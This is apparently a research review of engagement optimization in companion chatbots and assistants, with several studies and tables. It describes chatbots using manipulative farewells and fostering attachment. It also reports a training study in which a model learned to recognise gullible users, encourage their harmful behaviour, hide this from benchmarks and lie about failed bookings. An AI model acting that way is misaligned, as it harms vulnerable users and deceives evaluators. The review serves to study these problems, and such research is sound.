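To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell as instructed, and the chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

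| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm before you can leave") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
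| Claimed need ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics made people send more messages and stay longer. The paper reports increases of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large mainly because people in the control group sent almost nothing. The most effective tactic added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds. It was a teaser about "one more thing", and the least emotional of the five. One message should have been enough to find out what the thing was, so the chatbot's later replies probably helped to keep the conversation going.

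The researchers asked participants how they felt right after the chatbot's reply, then estimated how much of the extra use each feeling could account for. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint. Guilt and enjoyment didn't help explain any of the effects. These estimates are less certain than the effects in the table, because the researchers didn't assign feelings at random and participants reported them only after they had finished chatting.

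The list of feelings also left out politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 43% the participant answered courteously, sometimes while insisting on leaving. After the chatbot "grabbed" one participant, they offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Guilt may matter more with a companion someone has used for months than with one they started using 15 minutes ago. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who felt guilty about leaving a chatbot they had become attached to.

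The best evidence about enjoyment comes from a further experiment with 1,160 people, which compared only the hint and the neutral farewell. After a 15-minute chat, people who got the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got the neutral farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 compared with 58). Results after a five-minute chat were similar. This is the clearest case of a measure that rises when it should fall. People used the chatbot more without expecting to enjoy it more, and in three quarters of the conversations that the researchers read, they repeated that they wanted to leave. A developer who treated the extra messages as evidence of benefit would choose the hint over the neutral farewell.

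Measuring retention instead might not help. XiaoIce's developers argued that tricks fail in the long run because people stop coming back. The last column of the table supports this for restraint, demands and claimed need, which made people more inclined to quit. But the hint, which held people longest, made no significant difference to how inclined they were to quit. People stated these intentions after reading one exchange, so actual users might tire of the hint after hearing it repeatedly.

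The experiments have two weaknesses. Participants were following the software's instructions when they said goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue. And the neutral farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies all left something to respond to. A friendly question, such as one about tomorrow's plans, might have prolonged the chat almost as much. Adding one as a second control would show how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure.

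### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers far longer use, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Its 19 participants reported psychological harm from chatbots, and all of their logs show signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel.

The researchers defined 28 behaviors and used a language model to label each message with any that its sender showed, checking only the behaviors that applied to that sender. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time. The match was 95% for each of two of the most relevant behaviors, the chatbot expressing romantic interest and the chatbot claiming or implying sentience, but each figure comes from only 20 messages.

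On average across participants, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21% of its messages. In 15 of the 19 logs, the user expressed romantic interest at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline.

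To relate these behaviors to conversation length, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each one:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message shows the behavior, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The ratio of messages remaining with the behavior to messages remaining without it is e^β₁, so a β₁ of 0.7 means about twice as many remain with the behavior. The ratio is above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 for claims of sentience.

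The regression can't show that declarations of love prolong conversations. It compares messages at the same relative position, and the halfway point of a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, compared with 10 in a 20-message conversation. The regression therefore mostly measures whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. They would do so even if romance had no effect on length and tended to come up after people had been talking for hours. The researchers acknowledge that these topics "could promote or result from" heavy use.

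The regression also doesn't adjust for differences between participants. One participant accounts for 31% of the messages, and two account for nearly half. If someone tends to be romantic and to have long conversations, the difference between that person and the others will look like an effect of romantic messages.

The way people entered the sample probably strengthens the association further. Someone who found a chatbot's declaration of love creepy and closed the app would have had little harm to report, so the sample lacks many of the short romantic conversations that would weaken the pattern. Distress can also come before heavy use. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worsening mental health.

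A developer could test for a causal effect by giving a random half of users a chatbot that is still kind but no longer returns declarations of love. The developer could then compare how long the two groups talked and how they were doing. The test carries some risk for people who are already attached. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play.

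### How training can single out susceptible users

If only a few people respond to emotional pressure, training may teach a model to use it only on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now well out of date, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by another language model.

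In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

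Training favors a model that treats susceptible users differently, as long as something in the conversation identifies them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. A model that advises everyone well pleases the other 980, and one that encourages everyone pleases only the 20, but a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000. The result held even without an explicit description of the susceptible users as gullible.

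Average scores hide this behavior. If the model gave harmful advice to 18 of the 20 susceptible users, only 1.8% of all its replies would be harmful. A standard benchmark might not catch even those, because its prompts contain few of the cues that trigger them. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training data, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

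This is only indirect evidence about engagement, because the reward was a rating and the conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to make the behavior noticeably worse. Still, the same arithmetic applies if the reward is another message and only a few lonely users reply when the assistant pleads with them to stay. The average conversation would barely lengthen, and most users would never see the behavior.

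Later studies have used real people, but they haven't repeated the training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and actions change. It doesn't test whether training on user feedback produces the tactics.

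*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences in how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika treated users across about 47,000 turns of real conversation. In comparisons the paper calls exploratory, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 also asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. That may be bad support, but we wouldn't expect it from a model that had learned to keep vulnerable people talking.

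### When the user becomes attached

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with simulated users who gradually become attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played characters such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over as many as 12 turns, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, relied on it in place of people, or did all three. In a control condition, the character did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026.

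A judge model scored each reply on several signals, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment), with 1 as neutral. Averaged over all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.26. GPT-5 and its smaller version scored about 0.4, two Gemini models about 0.8, and two Grok models 0.82 and 0.99. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." EUDAIMONIA counts such assurances of constant availability as hooks.

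When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models (all but the two Claude models) encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control condition. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, only four did. GPT-5.2 gave the lowest score on the scale to only 9% of turns, compared with 52% for the main judge, so its scores had less room to rise above the control condition.

The ranking of the models is the firmest result because it hardly changed between judges. This agreement also makes it less likely that the Claude models came out best because the main judge, a Claude model, favored them. But no people rated the replies, so it's uncertain how a given score relates to harm.

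A model that does well on CoMPASS might still plead with users who try to leave. The benchmark scores how a chatbot responds to a simulated user who pushes for intimacy, not whether the chatbot starts applying pressure itself. The simulated user also has instructions to keep escalating when the chatbot resists, so the length of these conversations doesn't show what would keep a real person talking. The conversations may also be too short at twelve turns. In one preliminary run of 36 turns, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved".

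Models of different sizes from the same company scored more like each other than like models of similar size from other companies. Singh and colleagues infer that training after the text-prediction stage matters more than size. That's plausible, but companies also differ in their data and in other ways, and the scores don't show which part of training is responsible.

### Is engagement training the cause?

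There is good theoretical reason to suspect that engagement training encourages emotional pressure, because continuation labels get most goodbyes backwards. A friendly "good night" counts as bad if the user then goes to bed, while begging the user to stay counts as good if they answer "I really have to go". A reward model trained on enough such cases would probably score pleading above a polite farewell.

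The evidence that this has happened is much weaker. Chai is the only audited app whose developers have described training a reward model on continuation labels, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells apart from Flourish. Chai may have changed its methods between that work in 2023 and the audit. Flourish's rate of zero fits the theory better, since Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to isolate the effect of its incentives.

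The behavior could also have other sources. Many fictional characters beg their lovers to stay, and a model trained on such text may imitate them when it plays a companion. The people who write a character's description may ask for clinginess, and users may give it high ratings. A company can also pressure users without training a model to do so. When a user tried to delete their account, one app displayed a warning that referred to "the love that we shared", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon*. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the tactics in their audit arose.

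*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls attachment "a predictable consequence" of systems optimized for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. But this doesn't show that a particular app rewarded engagement. Companion apps rarely publish their training rewards, and Chu and colleagues point out that transcripts can't reveal them. Their method estimates which reward would best explain a chatbot's replies, but very different training could produce the same replies.

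Researchers could test the theory without access to any company's system by training two copies of an open model on the same companion conversations. One copy would learn from labels showing whether the user continued the conversation, and the other from users' ratings, given the next day, of whether the conversation had been worth their time. The researchers would then say goodbye to each copy a few hundred times and count how often it responds with a plea to stay.

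## Return visits: satisfaction or dependence

A companion app that pleads with people to stay at bedtime may keep them talking for another minute, but they can still choose not to open it the next day. Developers therefore often trust return visits more than conversation length, much as Bing's engineers trusted sessions per user more than total queries. Return visits and conversation length can diverge, as they did on Chai.

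The case for using retention as a training signal assumes that people can leave a product, that they return if they expect it to help them, and that their expectations become more accurate as they see what it does for them. If all three assumptions hold, someone who keeps coming back is probably benefiting, and a developer can learn this without asking. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it infers what people want from what they choose.

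The argument works well for someone who uses an assistant to write invoices. They can check the invoices, and they could switch to a competitor within minutes. The premises are less likely to hold for someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a breakup.

### Two selves

People don't always choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

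Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2, and takes the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the reflective self, but after each one there is only a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until one fails to grab the impulsive self. If the user visits at all,

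items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. In the invented example below, v is 2, W is 1, and q is 0.8 except in the last row.

| Version of the product | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 |
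| Somewhat compulsive | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Too compulsive | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.875) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Two of the versions keep people for eight items, but one gives them four times as much benefit as the other. A developer who watched only session length couldn't tell them apart. As the product became more compulsive, the developer would see use climb from five items to nine and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey. This can happen even if the developer wants to help, because the platform in the model would maximize benefit if it could observe it.

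In the model, retention is a better signal of user benefit than session length. The reflective self decides whether to start a session, and does so only if it expects to gain, so a return is evidence that the net benefit is above zero, but not of how large it is. The user in the example keeps returning while the benefit falls from 5 to 1. Some real users would quit earlier than others, so falling retention would give a developer some warning. By then, many of the remaining users would also be benefiting much less than before.

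A product that is hard to put down isn't necessarily bad for people. Suppose the more compulsive items are also more valuable, with v = 2 + p. The net benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to 0.55, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9.

The model was built for feeds, and some of its assumptions fit assistants badly. Writing a message takes more effort than scrolling, so a smaller share of turns may be impulsive. But people sometimes open an app without thinking, and then even a return visit is weak evidence of what they want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out a central feature of addiction, which is that past use changes how much someone wants or enjoys further use.

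### Leaving requires somewhere to go

The first premise, that people can leave, depends partly on W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. For a companion app with v = 0.9, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, a session has a net benefit of −1.5 when W is 1, and the user stays away. If the user's closest friend then moves abroad and W falls to 0.5, the net benefit rises to +1.5, and the user comes back every evening even though the app hasn't improved.

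A user's return visits are good evidence that the app is better than their other options, and it may comfort them. But retention would also rise if the app had led the user to neglect a friendship. The user could make a sensible choice every evening and still end up worse off than before they installed the app.

People also return because of practical barriers to switching. An assistant may have stored a year of a user's projects and preferences, or an employer may have licensed only one product. These users may be getting good service, but their return visits don't show that they are.

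### Waiting for the impulse to fade

If impulses fade faster than the memory of something useful, the timing of a return could reveal which of them caused it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this idea into a statistical method. The researchers, who all worked at Meta, assume that each visit temporarily raises the rate of later visits in two ways:

visit rate = μ + the sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

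Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since a given past visit. One visit directly triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these effects fade, with impulse assumed to fade faster (β₁ > β₂). The method therefore treats content as compulsive if it brings people back only within minutes, and as useful if it still raises the visit rate much later.

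In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day and the two α's are equal, the impulsive pull is four times as strong as the useful one right after a visit. The two pulls are equal after about 11 hours, and after a day the impulsive pull is a fifth as strong as the useful one. A return the next day would therefore be much better evidence of value than a return after ten minutes.

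Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough visits make it possible to recover both effects. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated usefulness gave users the highest benefit possible, while optimizing for a mixture of usefulness and compulsion gave them about half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. But the researchers generated the data from their own model, so the results show only that the method works when the model is right. One experiment also used about a million visits by a single simulated user, or 2,800 years at one visit a day, so a company would have to pool similar users, as the paper suggests.

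The method's weakest point is its assumption that usefulness outlasts impulse. It can't separate the two when they fade at the same speed, and the researchers say they don't model long-term addiction. If someone has longed for a chatbot every evening for months, that longing fades slowly, so the method would count it as usefulness. The method is therefore least reliable for dependence, meaning use that people find hard to reduce or that continues without serving them.

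The method can also misjudge quick returns. It assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is reasonable for a feed. With an assistant, the user chooses the topic, which often follows from the last visit. A programmer who tries a fix and comes back ten minutes later with the next step would look impulsive.

Agarwal and colleagues expect real users to violate some of their assumptions, but they think return visits will indicate satisfaction correctly more often than likes or watch time. That seems plausible for visits after a long gap, since few impulses last three weeks. The same reasoning doesn't extend to counts of daily active users, because, as they warn, a company can raise these by making each session compulsive enough to bring people back the next day.

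### When experience doesn't correct expectations

Experience with an assistant makes people's expectations more accurate only if they find out how well it served them. Someone given a faulty spreadsheet formula finds out in seconds, but someone who takes an assistant's advice not to apologize to their sister never learns how she would have responded to an apology.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice of this kind. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

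In their main experiment, 800 adults recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had instructions, assigned at random, to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Another 804 people read a fictional conflict and a single reply that either sided with them or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the assistant took their side.

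| Rating | Own conflict, live chat | Fictional conflict, one reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.04 | +2.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.45 |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.61 (13% higher) | +0.83 (13% higher) |

People were thus more inclined to return to an assistant that had made them less willing to make up with someone. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Participants called the flattering assistant objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. If that is typical, people wouldn't learn to expect less from the assistant by returning to it.

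But the comparison is flawed because the other assistant had instructions to treat people's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people disliking harsh criticism. A third, neutral version would have separated the two effects. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers also asked about future use immediately after the chat and didn't check who came back.

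In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and again find that participants were less willing to repair relationships after a single conversation. The Decoder notes that neither a neutral tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI removed the effect.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The argument's conclusion, that people who return often are benefiting, can also be tested directly. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested it in a four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant got a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day.

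The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. A third used text, a third used a neutral voice and a third used a more engaging voice. Within each of these groups, some received a personal topic every day (such as their most treasured memory), some a practical one (such as saving money), and some no topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

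The revised report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found that the conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in. This contradicts a simple reading of the retention argument, in which the heaviest users should benefit most.

The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because nobody assigned the amount of use at random. The chatbot may have taken time away from friends, or lonely people may have turned to it more. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps account for the second possibility, but not for events during the month, such as a job loss that left someone both lonelier and freer to chat.

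The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT helped or harmed people on average. Participants ended the month less lonely and with less contact with others, but all of them had used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so they would have missed anything that developed in the first few days.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* summarizes an early analysis that found less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment can mislead because the voice itself may change how long people talk. If an engaging voice keeps almost everyone talking for 20 minutes, but only lonely people type for that long, then among 20-minute users, those using the voice will be less lonely on average even if the voice has no effect on loneliness.

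The same paper covers ordinary use of ChatGPT. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the heaviest users of its voice mode differed only slightly from a random sample of voice users. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users over time, using automated classifiers to detect signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. These signs were rare in most people's conversations and mostly stayed level or declined, but they became more frequent for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increase. A retention figure for all 6,000 would combine this group with people who simply use the assistant a lot.

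### Wanting it more and liking it less

People usually want what they like, but they can also crave something they barely enjoy, as some smokers do with cigarettes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in chatbot use. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to produce five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

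After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Meanwhile, sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of wanting, grew in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

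People wanted the warm, relationship-seeking versions more but didn't benefit more from them. They rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful, and emotional health after four weeks differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations. People who talked with the warm versions felt slightly better right after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell.

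| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23.0% as showing signs of dependency formation. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if the two trends were independent and each equally likely to go up or down, a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance. The random assignment gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11 people. So the chatbot's warmth seems to contribute, but most people with this pattern would probably have shown it anyway.

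The trial didn't measure voluntary returns, since participants were scheduled to have a conversation every weekday. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sorry to lose something without being dependent on it. Still, the results suggest that selecting for return visits might favor a model like the moderately warm version, which produced the most attachment and the most interest in future companionship, with no sign that it helped people more.

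A smaller trial of 183 participants, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect, especially one confined to a few users.

### Five reasons to come back

A log records a return visit the same way whatever the reason for it, and only some reasons suggest that the last visit went well.

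| Reason for returning | What it suggests about benefit | Data that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Earlier help was probably good enough to try again | A new topic, and signs that the user used the last result |
| Unfinished task | Good if the project is long, bad if the last answer failed | Whether the first message adds a step or reports an error |
| Habit | Good if the user is glad of the habit | Visits at fixed times that continue when the replies get worse |
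| No alternative | The assistant is better than what remains | Whether the user still returns after getting access to another option |
| Notification | Very little | Return rates when the company withholds notifications at random |

Of the influences on return visits, notifications are the easiest to test. Suppose 36 out of 100 users return on a given day when they get a notification, and 30 out of 100 return when they don't. The notification accounts for 6 of the 36 returns, and a developer can subtract those 6 before judging quality.

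The user's first message also makes it fairly easy to tell whether a task is new or unfinished. But a failed answer can lead to a visit that looks like a new task, as when a user starts a fresh conversation to escape the old one's mistakes.

Detecting habit or dependence requires evidence from outside the usage log. A developer could pay a random half of willing users to take a week off, then compare the two groups' mood, sleep, work and time with friends. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar experiments on social media, in which people who stopped seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If people who took a break from an assistant got less done and were glad to have it back, their earlier visits were probably worthwhile. If they felt better without it but went back to using it as often as before, a developer who measured success by retention had been counting dependence as success.

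A break from the chatbot would also help with people who lack alternatives, but only if the developer asks what they did instead. Someone who called a friend and someone who sat alone might both say they missed the chatbot.

### Frequent returns that help

Many people have good reasons to use an assistant every day. A blind person may ask it to read the mail, and someone who has moved to a new country may need help with official letters for months. They come back because new letters keep arriving, not because the assistant failed to help with the old ones. A drop in their visits might mean that the assistant has started making mistakes.

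Sometimes the repetition itself produces the benefit. A language learner usually gets more from ten minutes a day than from an hour on Sundays, and a habit helps because the learner no longer has to decide each morning whether to practice. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self is then doing what the reflective self wants. A limit on daily sessions would interrupt this learner just as it would someone trying to cut down.

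Kirk and colleagues' results are also compatible with much chatbot use being beneficial. Liking and wanting rose together in 45.2% of participants, about twice the share who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The cold versions became more engaging over the month, so people can come to value an assistant that doesn't try to befriend them. People who discussed politics every weekday ended the month in slightly better emotional health than a separate group who had only one conversation, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups.

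Even emotional attachment to a chatbot can accompany higher well-being. The Chinese newsletter 倔牛聊陪伴AI (2026), in *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？* ("Is chatting longer with an AI companion always better?"), describes a survey of 612 users of companion apps in China. Those who were more attached to their chatbot tended to be less lonely and more satisfied with life. The newsletter also describes a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, which instead found lower well-being among people who used it mainly for companionship. Because both are surveys, they can't establish whether the chatbots caused either pattern.

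The same article reports an experiment in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a person, and a week-long study in which the relief returned after each conversation. Relief that lasts an evening could bring someone back every day without changing how lonely they are at the end of the month. Such relief may still be worth having, provided it doesn't replace something that would have helped more.

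## Simulated users that do not leave

Developers have to wait days to find out whether people come back, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations. Many therefore train and test assistants with a user simulator, usually a second language model that plays the user. A simulator is cheap and can continue the same conversation from several different replies, which no person can do. But simulated users often stay when real ones would leave, so an assistant trained with them learns little about what makes people leave.

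### How a simulated conversation ends

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a small model to ask useful questions. Rewarding each reply separately discourages questions because a question doesn't solve anything by itself. For each draft reply, they therefore ran three simulations in which GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for up to two more turns. They scored the resulting conversations on task success and on a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. They also subtracted up to one point from the score, with a larger penalty for conversations with more total text.

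A simulated conversation can end when the simulator writes a stop marker, a separate check finds that the goal is complete, or the program reaches a turn limit. CollabLLM's simulator writes the marker when the user's goal seems to have been met or the assistant seems unable to help. By contrast, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports that in τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, the simulated user stops only once it has achieved the goal in its instructions, so it can't, for example, change its mind about wanting a flight.

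*SIM-UT* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients how urgently they need care, limits conversations to ten turns. The simulated patients who stopped earlier did so mainly because they were satisfied. A real patient might also stop answering halfway through the questions, and developers would especially want to know about those cases.

Tests with real people can also fail to show when users would leave. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with their model or one of two others. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their model, and people finished 10.4% faster. But every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show who would have quit sooner.

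### Testing when a simulator stops

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users end conversations when real users do. They gave each simulator real conversations from the PRISM collection and checked whether it wrote a stop marker where the real user had left. They compared ordinary assistants, prompted to play a user, with models they trained on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Each training conversation had a stop marker after the last reply.

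They scored the simulators with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the simulator's exits that match real ones, and recall is the share of real exits that it reproduces:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 conversations have four turns each, so users could have left after any of 400 replies and did leave after 100 of them. A simulator that leaves only twice, both times correctly, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 2%, for an F1 of about 4 out of 100. One that leaves after every reply has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%, for an F1 of 40.

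Naous and colleagues also tested whether simulators keep behaving like users. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator that supplies the answer has reverted to the assistant's role. In another test, the assistant can't answer a question and suggests a different topic. The simulator should stick to its original request.

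| Simulator | Leaving at the right time (F1) | Stays in the user's role | Sticks to its request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 3.5 | 78% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 3.5 | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 15.3 | 80% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.4 | 39% | 71% |
| UserLM-1b, trained as a user | 56.8 | 91% | 94% |
| UserLM-8b, trained as a user | 63.5 | 94% | 95% |

The paper's text gives the F1 range for prompted assistants as 3 to 15, although GPT-4o scored only 1.4. A simulator that almost never ended the conversation would score about the same. The prompted assistants also slipped back into the assistant's role in roughly 20% to 60% of the tests. GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version on all three measures, so a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

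UserLM-8b did much better, but it still often left at the wrong time. If its precision and recall were equal, then for every 100 real exits it would miss about 36 and leave about 36 times when the real user stayed. No simulator could score 100, because one person may stop for dinner at a point where another asks another question.

The last column also matters for engagement. Prompted assistants accepted the change of topic in 11% to 45% of cases. An assistant trained on such simulated users could learn that proposing a new topic is an easy way to continue a conversation, even if most people would ignore the suggestion.

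### What a better simulator still gets wrong

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, compares newer simulators over whole conversations. The researchers gave each simulator a task with one to seven requirements and had it talk to an assistant. They also introduced UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained first on real users' messages and then with reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the simulator conveys the requirements and when a second model classifies its messages as a real person's.

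Assistants prompted to play users give too much information too early. Real users stated 56% of their requirements in their first message, compared with 70% to 77% for the two prompted assistants in this comparison. An assistant that practices on such simulated users has less need to ask questions. Models trained on real users' messages wander off the task instead. Gul and colleagues call a message empty if it conveys none of the requirements. Only 6.9% of real users' messages were empty, compared with 18.6% to 50.5% for most fine-tuned simulators.

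| Measure | Real users | Prompted assistants | UserLM-8b | UserLM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the user ends | 100% | 22–91% | 38% | 83% |
| Messages that only repeat earlier requirements | 33% | 36–57% | 24% | 33% |
| Empty messages | 6.9% | 3.6–24.2% | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Words used per requirement | 34 | 77–190 | 204 | 59 |
| Valid conversations | 80.2% | 0.3–6.7% | 13.0% | 46.2% |

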